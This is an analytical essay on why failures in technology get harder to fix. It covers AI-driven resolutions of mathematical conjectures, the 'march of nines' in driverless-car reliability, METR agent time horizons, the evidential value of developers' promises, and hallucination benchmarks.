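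Later researchers dispute the broader conclusion. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research had increased, but firms' growth had declined after allowing for the growth in their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might just have become harder to sell.

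That could help explain slow economic growth, but it doesn't affect the result for Moore's law, where the outcome is measured in transistors, not money. Patents are also an awkward measure of difficulty, because a firm can file more of them while each one solves a smaller problem. But Fort and colleagues found a fairly steady link between a firm's patents and its productivity, which would be surprising if patents had become trivial. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the work of Bloom and colleagues alongside other evidence, and the claim in its title still seems about right.

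### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is an unusual test case because its unsolved problems are public and many have dates. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. The times to resolution fitted a constant rate, with half of the conjectures resolved after about 100 years. If the selection effect had been strong, the rate should have fallen as conjectures aged, but it didn't. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians made up for the effect, or perhaps conjectures become notable only after the easy ones have been solved, so the list contained few easy problems. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the data.

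At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about two out of 100 notable conjectures in three years. The pace was much faster in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. During a wave of results from AI, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

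The ranking measures attention, not difficulty or age. But people have usually put a lot of effort into a problem that many papers mention and nobody has solved. Even so, a long history of failed attempts did not mean that a problem would stay unsolved. Some very old problems were settled in these months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the Maxwell conjecture turned out to be false after 153 years.

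One explanation is that how hard a problem is depends on the method used. The famous open problems were left over from generations of human work, so they were hard to solve with the methods people had. They need not be equally hard for a system that works differently. When a new method arrives, problems are partly sorted again by how hard they are for that method.

One large release fits this explanation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published papers on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its system, or 9%. The papers covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, or 18%, so the important problems were apparently no harder for the system than the rest.

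AI's results are not confined to problems that a single counterexample can settle, which a sceptic might consider easy. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release they made up 21%.

The same release also suggests that a new selection has begun. OpenAI's system fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, which is about 6% of everything it attempted, and it solved special cases of most of the others. Neither people nor this system have fully solved the problems that remain. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier announcement from OpenAI had a success rate of 45%. The drop to about 6% looks like the selection effect, but it is weak evidence because the new results took an average of only about three hours of ordinary computing each, while the earlier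 effort used very large numbers of AI agents working together.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. He hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. The tracker *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows that the share of problems resolved has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since its first snapshot. But some of the 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025 had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list.

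The example used a fixed set of 100 problems, but users of a real technology keep finding new failures as they try new things. In mathematics, anyone can produce unlimited open problems by asking for ever more distant digits of pi. Terence Tao (2026) argues that good problems are much scarcer and that mathematicians are now using them up in a "non-renewable fashion". The number of remaining problems therefore depends heavily on who decides which ones to include.

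Failures in mathematics are also relatively easy to fix quickly. As djbinder notes, a theorem stays proved, so one success in a thousand attempts is enough, whereas a product that works that rarely is useless.

### Failures that need a different method

Even the hard problems in the example yield to enough effort, but some real failures may not. Vaupel and Yashin describe a "mover-stayer" model, in which one group is at risk of some event and the other is immune to it. In a technology, the immune group corresponds to failures whose fix rate is practically zero under the current approach, so doubling the effort makes no difference. For instance, if one voice completely drowns out another in a recording, further training cannot help a transcription system recover words that the microphone never picked up.

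Suppose that 5 of the 20 hard problems are like this. With constant effort, 49 problems remain after one year instead of 48, 29 remain after two years in both cases, and 17 remain after five years instead of 16. These totals are too close to tell the two situations apart. But if effort doubles every year, the difference becomes obvious. After six years, between five and six problems remain instead of about one, and the total never falls below five.

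The fix rate is zero only for the approach in use. If someone finds a method that makes those five problems as easy as the first 80 were, about three of them will be fixed within a year, even after a decade without progress. Language models were such a method for Bar-Hillel's pen sentence.

Whether more effort can find the new method depends on the kind of effort. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a procedure that decides whether any equation of a certain type has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. The same question about fractions stayed open because the known route required a special kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues describe how OpenAI's system solved the fraction version with a proof that doesn't need the formula. Further attempts to find the formula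 might have kept failing indefinitely. But OpenAI had not limited its general system to that route, and the system found another while working through thousands of problems.

People can also be wrong about which problems need a radically new idea. The same release contained a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. According to the mathematician Frank Calegari, no one had imagined that the result could be proved without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yet the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together.

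It is therefore risky to declare that a failure needs a different method just because it has lasted. A better test is to see how many of a group of similar failures get fixed when effort rises sharply. In the example, ten times the original effort would fix about 8 of the 20 hard problems within a year. If it fixed none, the fix rate would almost certainly be much lower than 0.05. The survival of a single failure is much weaker evidence, because an ordinary hard problem has a 61% chance of surviving the same year.

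## From a working demonstration to a reliable product: the case of driverless cars

A technology can do a task correctly most of the time and still fail too often to be useful. Driverless cars were like this for years. In about 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close to finished. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was still "not even near done".

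One perfect ride is very weak evidence of reliability. Suppose that one car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 hours on average, and another every 10,000 hours. A half-hour ride has about a 95% chance of going perfectly in the first car and almost a 100% chance in the second. A passenger who has just had a perfect ride can therefore hardly tell which car it was, although one is a thousand times safer. Even in the worse car, twenty rides in a row would all go perfectly more than a third of the time.

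The evidence is weaker still if the developers chose the route. Karpathy is "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations, especially those prepared just to show him, and thinks slightly better of those he can try himself.

### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the long delay by describing reliability as "a march of nines". Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A demonstration usually has only one nine. He claims that each further nine takes about the same amount of work.

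| Success rate | Failures in 10,000 trips | Gain in percentage points | Total work if every nine costs the same | Total work if each nine costs as much as all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.09 | 4 | 8 |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 0.009 | 5 | 16 |

Failures fall tenfold from each row to the next. But after the second row, the same work raises the success rate by only 0.9 points instead of 9, so anyone who follows the success rate will think that progress has almost stopped.

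The last column shows a common misreading, that each nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones together. The total would then double with every nine, and the fifth alone would take eight units of work. Karpathy's rule is much more optimistic: "Every single nine is the same amount of work." It is still far less optimistic than the 80% fallacy, which implies that going from 90% to 99% would take only a tenth of the work needed to reach 90%, rather than the same amount.

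Karpathy offers no measurements to support the rule. He guesses that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, which would be 20 to 30 months for each.

In the earlier example of 100 problems, 80 easy and 20 hard, if every problem causes equally many failures and effort stays constant, the first tenfold cut in failures takes about 14 years, because the easy problems are fixed quickly. Each later cut takes about 46 years. This suggests that the rule of constant effort per nine should hold only once the remaining problems are about equally hard. Before that, the early nines take misleadingly little effort.

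Waymo's test records give a rough check. California required companies to report how often their test cars "disengaged", meaning that the software failed or the safety driver had to take over. The figures below are the miles in Waymo's yearly reports to the state divided by the number of disengagements.

| Report for | Miles per disengagement | Change on the previous report |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | – |
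| 2016 | 5,128 | 4.1 times |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1.1 times |
| 2018 | 11,154 | 2.0 times |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 1.2 times |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 2.3 times |

The distance grew 24-fold in about five years, which is 1.4 nines, or more than three and a half years for each. Progress was real but uneven, and it was fastest at the start. An observer in 2016 who expected the first year's fourfold gain to repeat would have forecast almost 1.5 million miles per disengagement by 2020, about 50 times too many. (The companies had some freedom in deciding what to count, and they could change where they tested, so these numbers are only a rough guide to reliability.)

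Karpathy thinks production software resembles driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel objected that developers of driverless cars had to spend much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already supply. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models supply, since language models still have many gaps. But he agreed that software spreads much faster than anything that has to move in the physical world.

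### How errors add up over a task

A driverless car's success rate depends on whether it is measured per mile or per trip. A car that drives 99% of miles without a dangerous mistake completes only about 90% of ten-mile trips and 37% of 100-mile trips without one, since 0.99 to the 100th power is about 0.37. The same arithmetic applies to any task with 100 steps that must all go right. To complete 99% of such tasks, a system needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step, or one failure in 10,000 steps rather than one in 100.

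This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that any one of them ruins the task and that nobody corrects them. Correction makes a big difference, although people often quote the 37% as if it were a law. If the system corrects nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected error, and it completes about 90% of the tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. He used data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the horizon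 measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a certain length, the half-life *h*, just as a radioactive substance decays. On a task of length *t* the chance of success is 2^(−*t*/*h*), and *h* is the 50% horizon. To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p*, set the two equal and solve for *t*:

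*t* = *h* × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

If an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, it reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. For each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%), the tasks must be about ten times shorter.

### How well Ord's model fits

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula overestimates the 80% horizon, giving 44 minutes when applied to the 50% figure.

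In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton that let the rate rise or fall during a task. The rate is constant if a number called *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is lower. For every AI model Hamilton examined, *k* was below 1, usually around 0.6. The corrected formula raises the fraction ln(1/*p*)/ln 2 to the power 1/*k*. For GPT-5 it gives an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes, much closer to METR's 25 minutes.

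| Success rate wanted | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

A falling failure rate helps on very long tasks. But if two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one whose failure rate falls must fail more often on short tasks, so its 99% horizon is shorter. It's unclear how much shorter. The 99% horizon in Hamilton's model is a twentieth of the one implied by METR's curve, which fits the data slightly better. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain", though much useful work needs that level of reliability. METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

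One possible reason for the failure rate to fall during a task is the selection effect that Vaupel and Yashin described for released prisoners. If tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent, the agent fails early on the hard ones, and the attempts still under way are mostly at easy tasks.

There is good evidence that tasks do differ in this way. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that a system's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent.

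Many of an agent's failures are specific to particular tasks, and trying again won't help with those, so it is at best half right to describe the agent as failing at random with the same small probability each minute. But a developer who can recognize such tasks in advance can keep the product away from them and sell a reliable service for the rest, much as Waymo did with streets.

### Time horizons and the march of nines

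METR's trend can be used to estimate how long each of Karpathy's nines would take. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at seven months, possibly falling to four in 2024. On short tasks with a constant failure rate, doubling the horizon halves the failures, so each nine takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at seven months per doubling. If *k* is 0.6, each nine takes 5.5 doublings, or 39 months. In both cases, every nine takes the same time as long as the trend and *k* hold steady, as Karpathy's rule implies for a constant rate of work. Ord notes that *k* has changed little as models have improved.

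The trend has, if anything, become faster. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes 12 to 20 months. But a model that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes if the failure rate is constant, or two minutes if *k* is 0.6.

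The growth in time horizons is more reliable than the exact estimates. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under various assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but an error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

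Equal jumps on METR's chart are not equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why it must continue for longer tasks.

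The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, because they come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer. METR acknowledges this and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

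Part of that gap may exist only because Naam estimated the horizons from scores on another index. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. Still, a large gap probably remains. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, using OpenAI's November data, that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on this kind of work, compared with the week suggested by METR's tasks.

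### How many miles are enough

A car company faces the same difficulty in measuring high reliability, and its cars' mistakes can kill people. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost eight nines of reliability per mile.

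If a car's risk of a fatal crash is *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a company to be 95% confident that its car is at least as safe as human drivers, the car must drive so far without a death that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That distance is about 3/*r*, or 275 million miles at the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover it. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

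Even if each nine takes the same amount of work to build, as Karpathy's rule says, the formula implies that each takes ten times as much driving to verify as the one before, because *r* is ten times smaller. Strictly speaking, the miles count only for the version of the software that drove them, so a company that releases an improved version has to argue that the old evidence still applies.

Companies can learn from less serious crashes much sooner. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough for the same level of confidence. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, since fatal crashes may have different causes. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is no worse than that of human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles.

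### From the first demonstrations to the 2020 targets

Karpathy dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s, when a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. In 1995 two researchers from the same university, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer did 98.2% of the steering while they worked the pedals. This was nearly two nines (99%) on one part of driving, 25 years before the public could hail a car with no driver.

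The next advances came very quickly. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a 142-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best vehicle covered about seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years.

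Other companies set dates around 2020. Nissan announced in 2013 that it would sell several affordable self-driving models by 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services in 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. General Motors planned to start a taxi service through its subsidiary Cruise by the end of 2019.

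None of these predictions came true on time. Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis in December 2024, 14 months after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. These companies had money and skilled engineers, and some had impressive demonstrations, but their cars were far less reliable than they needed to be.

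### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the best-known forecasts, and their dates make them easy to check.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none |
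| January 2021 | Teslas would drive themselves more reliably than people that year | Drivers still had to supervise |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Tesla had small services in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in each car |

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it started giving some rides there with no employee in the car. Musk had expected the service to have a million cars in 2020, more than five years earlier.

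Musk's forecasts missed their dates, although Tesla's software improved a great deal over the same years. He expected the improvement but underestimated how much was needed. Tesla was also selling the feature in advance, which gave him a reason to sound confident. A car that needs its driver to step in only once a day, or even once a month, is impressive, but it still cannot carry a passenger with nobody at the wheel.

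Karpathy nevertheless prefers Tesla's approach to Waymo's. Waymo's cars carry more sensors, and in October 2025 he thought the cars were still too expensive to be profitable. He expects Tesla's method to spread more easily, but he is not a neutral judge, because he used to head Tesla's programme.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo limited itself to particular areas, mapped them in detail and tested its cars there with safety drivers before removing the drivers. In October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of suburban Phoenix. The service met the industry's target year, but only in a few suburbs with wide roads and dry weather.

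Waymo's service grew slowly for some years. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in its Los Angeles area that November. Waymo passed 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 100,000 that August and 250,000 in April 2025. It did not offer the public rides on freeways until November 2025. By late 2026 it was operating in 14 cities, and that September it gave 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone, or about 350,000 a week.

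Karpathy's description of such deployments in 2025 as "pretty minimal" is therefore out of date, at least for the number of rides. His stronger reservation was that people in remote centres help the cars, so companies have partly moved the human instead of removing them, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo says its remote staff answer questions from the car, such as which lane to use around an obstacle, while the software keeps control of the driving.

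Waymo's reliance on human help became a weakness in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still in the streets. No one could have predicted this from a success rate measured on ordinary days, when the cars' difficulties are mostly independent of one another.

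Another failure persisted after an attempted fix. In autumn 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software, but the district then recorded further violations, and in December the company issued a recall to correct the software again. By then its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, yet they still broke a basic traffic rule in one kind of situation.

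### How safe the cars are

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless very good. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian and 96% fewer that injured someone at an intersection. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 39% to 99%, but even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement.

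Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, and such comparisons depend on which human crashes the researchers count. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than it would expect from human drivers. This study isn't fully independent either, though an insurer has good reason to want the right answer.

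In 2024 the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has no such tie to the company, reviewed the 23 most serious crashes that Waymo had reported. In 16 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. This fits the low rate of injury claims and makes it unlikely that the favourable figures result only from how Waymo chose its comparisons.

None of this shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, less than half of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires even if there are no deaths. The evidence on injuries is already strong, as expected, because measuring them takes far fewer miles.

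### Late dates, limited areas

The forecasts were wrong by different amounts, depending on what they predicted. Brin expected ordinary people to experience driverless cars by 2017. That happened three years late in suburban Phoenix and about seven years late in San Francisco, and it still hasn't happened in most of the world. Musk's forecast of a million cars was wrong by much more, because he didn't account for the slow work of proving the system in one place after another.

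In about 2022, Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, which was good reason to expect similar services elsewhere. But Argo AI was closing, almost every target date had passed, and many people were saying that driverless cars would always be a few years away. The missed dates showed that companies had underestimated how reliable the cars needed to be, but not that this reliability was out of reach.

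Limiting the area also made the problem easier, because Waymo could leave out the roads, weather and local customs its cars handled badly and add them later. METR's results suggest why this works so well. If a system's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, avoiding those tasks immediately makes it more reliable, without any improvement in the system itself. But each new area may bring back some of the failures Waymo had avoided, so success in 14 cities is much better evidence that the cars will work in a fifteenth city with similar streets and weather than that they will work in a mountain village in winter.

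Karpathy's standard is driving at a scale where people no longer need a licence, and he said the end was "not near yet" by that measure. People in San Francisco have been able to take the driverless ride home they were promised since 2024, but people who expected to sell their cars in 2020 are still waiting for the technology that would let them do so.

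## What a developer's promise of a fix is worth as evidence

The companies that promised driverless cars by about 2020 knew far more about the technology than their customers did, and they still got the dates wrong. Developers may know things that outsiders don't, such as that the next version has passed internal tests. But promising a quick fix also helps a company sell its current product, raise money and hire people, whether or not a fix exists. A promise should therefore change a forecast less if developers often make such promises when no fix is coming.

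### How much a promise should change a forecast

Suppose that 100 companies each sell a product with a known fault, and that 30 of them will fix it within a year. Someone who knows only this should give any one company a 30% chance. Suppose also that 90% of those 30 promise a fix beforehand. The table compares two assumptions about how many of the other 70 make the same promise.

| Share of failing companies that promise | Promises from the 30 that succeed | Promises from the 70 that fail | Chance of a fix after a promise | Chance of a fix without one |
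|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 49 | 36% | 13% |
| 20% | 27 | 14 | 66% | 5% |

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 30 will fix a failure in their product, and 27 of those 30 promise to. If 70% of the other 70 companies also promise a fix, 49 promises fail and 27 are kept, so a promise raises the chance of a fix only from 30% to about 36%. If just 20% of them promise, 14 promises fail and 27 are kept, and the chance rises to about 66%. The difference comes entirely from how often the failing companies make promises.

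Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3, in the first case and 90/20, or 4.5, in the second. Multiplying the original odds (30 to 70) by the ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 would leave the forecast unchanged.

In a field where almost every company promises a fix, the lack of a promise is stronger evidence than a promise. A company in the first row that makes no promise has only a 13% chance of a fix, down from 30%, and that is a much bigger change than a promise produces.

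Promises from several companies may be little stronger as evidence than a promise from one, because executives in the same industry read the same research, compete for the same investors and hear each other's forecasts. Treating their promises as independent can greatly overstate the chance of a fix. Ten independent promises, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise that chance from 30% to about 86%.

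### What makes a promise informative

A promise is better evidence if a company that expected to break it would be reluctant to make it. Including a date and a measurable target helps, because other people can then find out if the promise was broken. A company that expects to fail can safely say that its product will get much better. Promising an error rate below 2% by next December is riskier, so some companies that expect to fail won't do it.

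It is useful for a developer to name the mechanism behind a promised fix because outsiders can then examine it. If the developer of a transcription system says that it will record meetings with several microphones and separate the voices before transcribing them, a competitor can try the same thing. A statement that the next version will be smarter gives outsiders nothing specific to try.

A developer's promise is better evidence if the developer would lose something by missing the date, such as having to refund every customer. The loss has to be large compared with what the developer gains by promising an early date. Tesla's customers paid for self-driving in advance, and Musk's dates would have been much better evidence if Tesla had had to refund that money when it missed one.

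The most direct evidence of whether a developer will deliver a promised fix is its record on earlier promises. In the first row of the table, companies keep 36% of their promises, which is also the chance of a fix after a promise. So an outsider who knows how often a developer has kept comparable promises can use that share and skip the rest of the calculation, though a handful of promises gives only a rough estimate. Marcus complains in *Promises are cheap* that technology executives can make forecasts without consequences, and he wants newspapers to print their past predictions and conflicts of interest alongside each new forecast. Marcus is a longstanding critic of the AI companies, but his advice would work just as well for critics' forecasts.

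### Promises that help bring about the fix

A promise is a sign of what the developer knows, but it can also change what happens. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, argue that people use shared expectations to choose research topics, justify their work and attract investment. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising Technology*, described how a promise becomes a requirement once funders and colleagues have accepted it, which puts the researchers under pressure to deliver. With Moore's law, for example, chip companies planned for the next doubling partly because they expected their suppliers and rivals to do so too.

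A promise can therefore be some evidence of a coming fix even if the person who makes it has no private knowledge. How much depends on how far extra money improves the chance of a fix. In the earlier example of 100 problems, doubling the effort raises the chance of fixing an easy problem within a year from 63% to 86%, but a hard one only from 5% to 10%. Even if a promise doubles a company's budget, the hard problem will very likely outlast the year. The money may also be taken from more useful work, as Bar-Hillel complained about machine translation.

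In *AI gets accurate*, Crovitz predicted that AI models would begin to stop making things up in 2024, because their developers earn money from companies and governments that insist on trustworthy information. (Crovitz is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for this purpose, so he had an interest of his own.) This is a good reason to expect developers to work on the problem, but such customers, like investors, also give developers a reason to promise success too early.

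### The promises about hallucinations

In June 2023, the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Bagler was using AI to invent recipes, and one imaginary ingredient could ruin a dish. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*, quotes Altman as expecting to get the problem "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years". Altman added that "at that point we won't still talk about these."

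Basheer (2023), in *“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman*, reported a firmer version of Altman's remark from the same event: "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." Readers of that version saw a promise to fix the problem, while O'Brien described optimism that stopped short of a commitment.

In the same month Mustafa Suleyman, then the chief executive of Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz reports that Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, asked Suleyman to elaborate and point to relevant papers, in effect asking how hallucinations would be eliminated, and that Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast. According to Marcus, Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" as still being wrong 20% of the time. Crovitz doesn't mention Suleyman accepting the bet, but the offer was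 useful because it led him to give a number that most readers of his post would not have guessed.

The headline of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) attributes that forecast to a former Google AI researcher. Suleyman's later forecast in *Agents of action*, that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate", was vaguer than his earlier one and could hardly fail to come true.

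Altman's less flattering remarks were better evidence than his promise. He told the Delhi audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth, and an executive rarely gains by saying this about his own product. ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports that he said later in 2023 that much of the value of these systems was closely related to the fact that they hallucinate. If developers believed that, removing hallucinations could also mean losing something they wanted to keep.

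Some people made the opposite error. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." Bender argued that language models only make things up, and that some of what they produce happens to be correct. Bender also predicted that if developers made the models right more often, the remaining errors would probably be in obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them.

### What the measurements show

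Models improved a great deal on simple factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one undisputed answer each, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 95.1% correctly in 2025 when it could search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that about 3% of the benchmark's answers are probably wrong, so there is almost no room left to improve. On longer answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models' hallucination rate fell to around 1% even without search.

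The results were very different on harder questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, from fields such as law, health and software. The models could not search and were told to answer only if confident, since declining was better than being wrong. Only three gave more correct answers than incorrect ones.

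Artificial Analysis, the testing company that publishes the benchmark, reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It also reports a hallucination rate, unusually defined as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. Both figures improved quickly over the following year.

| Date | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
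|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| Spring 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| Late 2026 | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon) |

The spring figures come from an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's results, and the latest come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Before producing the figures in the last row, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the table probably understates the progress.

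But no single model holds both records. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, which is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. It got 79% right, so it must be wrong on about 12% of the questions, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Wrong answers therefore make up 57% of the cases where it didn't get the answer right. A newspaper could report either 12% or 57% as the model's hallucination rate.

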